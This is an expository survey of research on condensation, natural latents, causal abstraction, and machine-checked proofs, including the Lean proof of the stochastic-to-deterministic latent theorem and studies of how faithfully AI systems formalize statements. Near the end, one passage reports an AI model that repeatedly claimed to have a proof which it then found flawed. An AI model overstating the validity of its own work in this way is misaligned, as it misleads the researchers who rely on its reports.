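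In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks for assumptions that make this bound useful. An "almost perfect" condensation has few latents, approximately meets the independence condition, and lets us recover each latent from any large enough part of the observations it contributes to. If different latents also contribute to sufficiently different observations, Eisenstat expects the latents of two such condensations to match one to one. Without this last condition, a few of Bob's latents should still determine each of Alice's. Eisenstat's September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, presents an approximate uniqueness theorem under "natural information-theoretic hypotheses".

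Realistic data that meets such assumptions is harder to find. Eisenstat's main example uses hidden dice with unknown biases, where each observation might be the sum of two rolls, and Eisenstat would like less artificial examples. In a picture of a tree, the latent for the whole tree has to be recoverable without looking at the area around one branch. This works if the branch is much smaller than the tree, but not if their sizes are similar.

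A random walk has no clear separation of scales. One person might summarize it by its position halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on, while another uses slightly different times. These positions are their latents. A few of one person's latents nearly determine each of the other's, but the two sets do not correspond one to one. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best agreement we can expect.

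### How condensation relates to natural latents

In March 2026 researchers proved several results that connect condensation with the natural latents of Wentworth and Lorell. Suppose a condensation's score exceeds the entropy by at most ε for every group of observations. Then for any group, the latents that contribute to at least two of its members together form a weak natural latent with errors of at most ε. If we leave out one observation, each of these latents still contributes to at least one other, so the remaining observations nearly determine all of them.

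The stronger kind of natural latent, which any single observation determines, exists only if the latents that contribute to the whole group contain nearly all the information that any of its members share.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ describe dogs and X₃ describe a cat. All three share one bit about animals, the first two also share one bit about dogs, and each has a bit of its own. A perfect condensation has a separate latent for each of these bits. We can read off the natural latents for different groups from this condensation.

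| Observations | Strong natural latent |
|---|---|
| The two dogs | animal bit and dog bit |
| Either dog and the cat | animal bit |
| All three | none |

For all three animals together, the animal bit alone leaves the dogs dependent on each other. The dog bit can't be recovered from the cat, so the two bits together are only a weak natural latent.

Conversely, any strong natural latent gives a simple condensation, with the natural latent as the one shared latent and each observation as its own private latent. If the mediation and redundancy errors are at most ε, the excess in the score is at most 2ε. The agreement theorem for natural latents is therefore a special case of the one for condensations. A latent that contributes to every observation has no other latent above it, so it translates on its own.

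The two theories therefore pick out the same concept when there is only one level of shared structure. When there are several levels, condensation describes them all at once. One complaint about definitions based on redundancy is that they put facts about trees, soil and weather into one variable. Condensation partly addresses this complaint by putting facts shared by different sets of observations into separate latents. But if every photograph of a forest shows the trees, the soil and the weather, facts about all three still end up in the same latent.

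This extra detail has drawbacks. Most latents can be translated only in combination with those above them, and the number of possible latents doubles with each new observation, so 20 observations allow more than a million. The theory provides a way to score a set of latents but no practical way to find a good set. Like the theory of natural latents, it ignores how much computation is needed, which Demski considers a limitation.

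Demski also finds the rule about tags artificial. If clerks had a better index and unlimited storage, they could keep a separate compressed answer for every combination of questions. They would then need no shared notebooks, and so no shared concepts. Demski suggests that a better theory might balance the work of retrieving information against the space needed to store it.

Like the agreement theorem for natural latents, the one for condensation applies only when the agents assign the same probabilities to the observations. The cable example applies to condensation too, because each agent's natural latent gives a nearly perfect condensation of that agent's predictions.

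### What about interventions?

Natural latents and condensation depend only on probabilities, which do not determine what an intervention would do. Suppose two lamps are always both on or both off. Their shared state is an exact natural latent. In one building, a hidden switch controls both lamps, but in another, a sensor turns the second lamp on or off to match the first. If both lamps are on and we force the first one off, the second stays on in the building with the switch and goes off in the building with the sensor. A model in which the shared state sets both lamps therefore predicts the effects of interventions correctly only in the building with the switch.

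Causal abstraction, which Jørgensen and colleagues used to relate models of groups and their members, requires these predictions to be right. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Lᵢ is the detailed model L after intervention i, and Run gives the resulting values of its variables. τ maps these values to values for the simpler model H, and ω maps interventions on L to interventions on H.

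In one of their examples, H is a circuit that takes four bits. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then outputs 1 if the two checks give the same result. L is a small neural network with a pair of hidden units for each check, and the units in a pair are equal exactly when the corresponding inputs match. To test whether L matches H, we can run the network on 0000, where both checks succeed, but replace the first pair's values with those from a run on 0100. If L matches H, the output should change from 1 to 0, and it does.

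This can confirm that a proposed concept plays the right causal role, but it does not determine which concept to test. Geiger and colleagues explain that any one-to-one relabelling of a model's complete states also satisfies the general condition if the interventions are chosen suitably, so a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs can count as one that first checks the last two. They also discuss a stricter condition, in which each high-level variable corresponds to its own separate set of detailed variables.

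Researchers have made more progress connecting the definitions of causal abstraction to one another. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) brings earlier definitions into one framework using category theory, which studies structures through the maps between them. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) takes a similar approach.

Factored space models offer another way to relate different levels of description. They start from a set of independent factors and treat every variable, detailed or simplified, as a function of those factors. Ordinary causal graphs have trouble combining detailed variables with a summary like temperature, because the detailed variables completely determine the summary. In a factored space model, two variables are structurally independent if they depend on no common factor. This holds exactly when they are statistically independent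 under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent.

Structural independence can distinguish between latents that condensation treats as equally good. If the shared and private bits are the factors, Alice's latent for X₁ is structurally independent of the shared bit because it depends only on the private bit. Bob's latent depends on both factors, and it stops being statistically independent of the shared bit if the private bit is biased. However, we had to choose the factors first, and our choice favoured Alice's latent.

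No theorem yet appears to connect causal abstraction or factored space models to natural latents or condensation. The lamp example shows that such a theorem would need causal assumptions as well as probabilities. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) comes closest. It assumes that some detailed variables determine hidden factors, which in turn determine other detailed variables, and proves that a model containing only the factors is then a valid causal abstraction. Under further assumptions, one can recover the factors up to simple relabelling without knowing them in advance. A theorem linking this result to natural latents or condensation would have to show when the factors also satisfy mediation and redundancy, or give a low conditioned score.

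## What has machine-checked proof settled so far?

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a theorem about natural latents that they expected to support nearly all their later work on the subject. Two readers found an error in the proof that October, and nobody could repair it. In August 2026 Lorell published a different proof, written with help from AI models and verified by the proof assistant Lean.

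### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The theorem is about whether a good stochastic natural latent always comes with a good deterministic one. Both kinds need a low mediation error. A deterministic latent also needs low H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), while a stochastic latent needs low redundancy errors I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), which measure how much information one observation adds about Λ once we know the other.

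If a stochastic latent combines a coin's type with an unrelated die roll, we can drop the roll. Noise and useful information are usually harder to separate. For example, the later digits of a coin's bias are mostly noise, but there is no obvious place to cut them off.

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if all three stochastic errors are at most ε, some latent has deterministic errors of roughly ε. They said 2ε or 3ε would be fine. Such a proof would let them use deterministic latents without losing generality.

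When the errors are zero, the proof is short. A value of X₁ and a value of X₂ are connected if they can occur together. If Λ is perfectly redundant, two connected values must imply the same probabilities for Λ, so all the values in a connected group must too. The group's label is then a deterministic natural latent, because either observation reveals it and it contains everything the observations imply about Λ. This argument doesn't extend to small errors, since a single very rare combination of values can join two groups.

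### The step that failed

In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof with a constant of 9 and two main steps. The first step, resampling, replaces the latent with a new value drawn from its distribution given X₁ alone. X₂ then adds nothing about the new latent once we know X₁, so one redundancy error is exactly zero.

In the second step, we improve the latent until we can't reduce one error without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell used calculus to argue that any two values of this latent imply either the same distribution over X₁ or distributions with no outcomes in common. If we merge the values that imply the same distribution, X₁ determines the merged latent.

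The first step works only if resampling does not make the other errors much larger. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) was supposed to prove this for the other redundancy error. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood tried to improve the constant, and after about 20 hours working through the proof they found that this claim was false.

For example, suppose one smoke alarm sounds with a tiny probability p, and a second sounds half the time when the first does and never otherwise. Let the latent be the state of the second alarm. The second alarm determines the latent exactly, and the first leaves one bit of uncertainty about it when that alarm sounds, so the redundancy errors are 0 and p bits.

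Now we resample the latent from the first alarm. The new latent is "silent" if the first alarm is silent, and the result of a fair coin toss if the first alarm sounds. When the second alarm is silent, the new latent can still reveal that the first one sounded, which is very surprising. The redundancy error is about 5p if p is one in a million and about 10p if p is one in a trillion. The ratio of the error to p grows without limit as p shrinks, so no constant bounds it.

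This example does not refute the theorem, because the second alarm's state was already a good deterministic latent. It refutes only the resampling step.

The mistake was in approximating KL divergence with a simpler formula based on the difference between the square roots of two probabilities. That formula is accurate if the difference is small compared with the square roots, but the proof shrank the probabilities and the difference together, so the difference stayed just as large relative to the square roots. For example, if one distribution gives an outcome four times the probability that the other does, the square root of its probability is twice the other's, however rare the outcome is.

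Gillen and Harwood first thought their counterexamples were rounding errors, because nearly all the probability was on one outcome, and Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in the code. They switched to arbitrary-precision software and discovered a bug in that too. With Lorell's help, they then found cases where the resampling step's error is unbounded. Wentworth and Lorell soon estimated an over 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

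That was too pessimistic. The translation theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper assumes deterministic latents, so it did not depend on the failed proof. But without that proof, they no longer knew how much the assumption excluded.

Later in October, Lorell showed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) that the resampling step does work when error is measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure compares each of two distributions with their average, so it stays finite even when one of them gives an outcome almost no probability. The result does not restore the original theorem, which uses KL divergence.

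### Was the theorem still true?

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood (2026) looked for counterexamples by computer. They compared the lowest possible total of the three errors for deterministic and stochastic latents. With two binary observations, the best deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic one. They found no larger ratio in tens of hours of searching, which included observations with three possible values.

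We can reconstruct their worst case by hand. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy that is wrong 11% of the time. The best deterministic latents are a constant and a copy of either bit, each with a total error of about 0.5 bits. A stochastic latent can do better. When the two bits agree, it equals their shared value 95% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, it is a fair coin toss. Its mediation error is 0.070 bits and each redundancy error is about 0.103 bits, for a total of 0.275 bits. The ratio of the deterministic total to the stochastic total is 1.82.

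For two binary observations that are each 0 half the time, Gillen and Harwood came close to a proof but had not shown that the best stochastic latent they found was the best overall. They also tried a more general approach. A constant latent has a total error of I(X₁; X₂), and a copy of one observation has a total error of H(X₁ | X₂) or H(X₂ | X₁). The theorem would follow if every stochastic latent had a total error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of these three errors.

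A reader pointed out why this cannot work in general. Suppose two strings share their first k bits, and each then has k random bits of its own. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, but all three numbers equal k. A proof therefore has to consider the very many deterministic latents that keep part of an observation.

In January 2026 Gillen and Harwood suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two, and one did so seven months later.

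### The theorem Lorell proved

There is a constant C with the following property. For any two observations X₁ and X₂ with finitely many possible values, some function Γ of the pair (X₁, X₂) satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ]

for every latent Λ. Lorell's Lean proof shows that C = 1771 is large enough.

The same constant works for every distribution, however many values the observations can take. If each of Λ's errors is at most ε, Γ's errors add up to at most 3 × 1771 × ε = 5,313ε. This is the conjecture from the bounty, but with a far larger constant than Wentworth and Lorell hoped for.

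The size of the constant in the bound matters in practice. If each of Λ's errors is a millionth of a bit, the bound on Γ's total error is about 0.005 bits, which is a strong guarantee. But for two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, the bound is about 1,771 bits, because the bias has no mediation error but two redundancy errors of about half a bit each. A latent that always takes the same value has an error of only 3.9 bits, the information the two batches share. The constant in the bound would have to be in single digits for the bound to be informative about this coin, and biased coins and dice were among the cases that motivated the problem.

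### A stricter version is false

One researcher who studied the proof disliked adding the errors together, because a sum allows Γ to have a higher mediation error than Λ if Γ's redundancy errors are low enough. The researcher wanted a guarantee that Γ's mediation error is no higher than Λ's and that its redundancy errors are at most a constant times Λ's. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, found a counterexample.

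Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. The latent reveals X₁ with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. The table compares this latent with two deterministic ones.

| Latent | Mediation error | Total redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals X₁ 1% of the time | 0.526 | 0.005 |
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 |
| Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0.469 |

The constant's mediation error is slightly too high for it to qualify. Any other deterministic latent Γ has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits. The four possible pairs of bits form a square in which neighbouring pairs share the value of one observation, and each side along which Γ changes adds 0.2345 bits to the redundancy error. Γ isn't constant and can't change just once around a closed loop, so it changes along at least two sides.

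The deterministic redundancy error is therefore at least 100 times the stochastic one. If the latent reveals X₁ with probability λ, the ratio is 1/λ, which has no upper limit. The stochastic latent does better because it can randomly mix two deterministic latents, a constant and a copy, in any proportion, while a deterministic latent has to be one or the other.

The counterexample works only if the mediation error must be no higher than Λ's. If the error can be even slightly higher, the constant latent qualifies once λ is small enough. The counterexample doesn't contradict Lorell's theorem, because the copy's total error is 0.469, lower than the stochastic latent's total of about 0.53.

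A conjecture that Wentworth and Lorell posed in May 2025 also fails. They asked whether there is always a redundant latent that contains nearly all the information in every other redundant latent, with errors at most a constant times theirs. Suppose X₁ is a random string of n bits and X₂ is a copy that is completely blank with a small probability ε. Each bit of the string is a redundant latent with an error of only ε, but the whole string has an error of nε. For any proposed constant, the conjecture fails if the string is long enough and ε is small enough. Proving the conjecture would have implied the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem, but the theorem does not depend on it.

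### Better constants and more observations

After Lorell published the proof, contributors to the Lean project used AI models to reduce the constant to 698 and later to 96. For the coin with unknown bias, a constant of 96 is still too large to be useful.

Lorell expected the true constant to be around 2 to 5. A later calculation showed that it is at least 1.948, so the worst case is worse than any that Gillen and Harwood had found. Searches over small examples had supported the right conclusion but underestimated the constant.

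Another contributor used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on that number. The Lean proof was valid, but the contributor noticed after publishing that it covered weak redundancy, where all but one of the observations may be needed, instead of the intended strong redundancy, where any one is enough. A later version covers strong redundancy, weak redundancy and everything in between.

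### What does the check certify?

Lean checks only that a theorem follows from its definitions and Lean's basic axioms, but that would have been enough to catch the faulty approximation from 2025. People still have to check that the formal definitions match the intended ones, that nobody added an assumption, and that no part of the proof is missing. Lean allows a placeholder called "sorry" for missing parts and warns when a proof contains one.

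Lorell's theorem has had unusually thorough checks on these points. Before Lorell's announcement, another researcher had written a formal statement of the same conjecture without using AI. That researcher then wrote a little code connecting Lorell's proof to this statement, and Lean accepted the result. The researcher also ran the proof through Comparator, a tool designed to resist attempts to trick the checker. Anyone who accepts the independent statement therefore does not need to trust the AI models that helped with the proof.

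An AI reviewing the version with the constant 698 rebuilt the whole project and found no placeholders and only Lean's three standard axioms. It also found that the new constant appeared in only one theorem, while the general theorems that other projects would use still had 1771. The mismatch was harmless, but someone reading only the project's description could easily have missed it.

The check also settled a question that informal work with AI had left open. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Claude Fable to prove the same result. The model claimed to have a proof with a large constant, but found and fixed flaws in it dozens of times. The researcher gave up after another week of trying to formalize the argument, unable to tell how much of it was valid.

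A verified proof can still give little insight. Lorell judged this proof unfit to write out in prose and had not studied its inner workings very carefully. It also gives no practical way to find Γ. Trying every possible function is impractical because, if each observation has four possible values, there are 16 pairs and over ten billion ways to group them. A proof with a constant near the best possible value would probably explain more, because a proof of a much weaker bound may not use the facts that determine the best one.

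The theorem makes it safer to work with deterministic latents, because a good one exists whenever a sufficiently good stochastic latent does. It does not make the stochastic latent itself deterministic, so an agent that uses a noisy concept may have to replace it with Γ before translating. One contributor who has worked on the constant doubts that the problem matters much to the wider research programme on natural abstractions.

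### How often do formal statements match the intended ones?

The mix-up between weak and strong redundancy is an example of a common problem. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled (Lean accepted it as a well-formed statement) and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10.

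The main system, an agent based on GPT-5.2 with access to Lean and search tools, produced a statement that compiled in 87.2% of cases, but the statement was also faithful by this measure in only 57.7% of cases. Human reviewers examined all 67 statements that compiled but failed the faithfulness check. They confirmed 54 as real errors and judged the other 13 faithful. So the agent produced a valid Lean statement with the wrong meaning in almost a quarter of all cases.

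In one example, the textbook stated that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. This assumes that the matrices are invertible, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the agent's translation but does not contain the identity. The translation is false, though it looks right to someone who doesn't know this convention.

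Feedback from Lean helped GPT-5.2 produce more faithful translations, but also many more unfaithful ones that compiled. Without any tools, the model produced 54 statements that compiled, of which 45 were faithful. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and 127 were faithful, so the number that compiled but were unfaithful rose from 9 to 76. Error messages help a model find a statement that Lean accepts, but that statement may not have the same meaning as the original.

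Newer models make far fewer mistakes. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled in 94.3% and 96.0% of cases, respectively. GPT-5.2, as the only judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but a closer review by two other AI models classified only 4 of these as real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work. Zhang and colleagues checked the review method against human judgments and found that it misses about one error in six, which would not raise the error count much.

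These results are encouraging for ordinary mathematics, but alignment concepts are a harder case. The test included no research-level mathematics, and the newer models may have seen the statements in training because the textbooks are publicly available. A textbook theorem about matrices also has a clear intended meaning. Researchers may still be deciding what they mean by a new concept, as with the choice between strong and weak redundancy, and a faithful translation won't fix a flawed definition.

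### What else have proof assistants checked?

Proof-based cooperation between programs is the other clear success. Duclaux and colleagues verified that FairBot cooperates with itself, and Levine reports that their project also includes an automated pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. Lean suits this work well because the programs are already formal objects, which leaves less room for a gap between the intended statement and the formal one.

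In 2018, Julian Parsert and Cezary Kaliszyk formalized the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, and proving it formally cannot settle whether capable agents must satisfy its axioms or what counts as an outcome.

Researchers have also published Lean proofs of a theorem about LeJEPA, a training method that teaches a network to represent related views of the same input similarly. They proved that if independent Gaussian variables generate the data through an unknown nonlinear process, the best possible representation recovers those variables up to rotation. A rotation can mix the variables, so the network might represent weighted sums of a gear's speed and temperature. An auditor could still extract the speed, but would first have to find the right combination of those sums.

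The theorems about MEG, discovering agents, causal world models and condensation all come with ordinary written proofs. Some are easy to check by hand, such as the proof that MEG is zero when decisions cannot affect the utility. Machine checking would be most useful for long arguments that add up many small approximation errors, such as the proof of the approximate agreement theorem for condensation, because the 2025 proof about natural latents failed at that kind of step.
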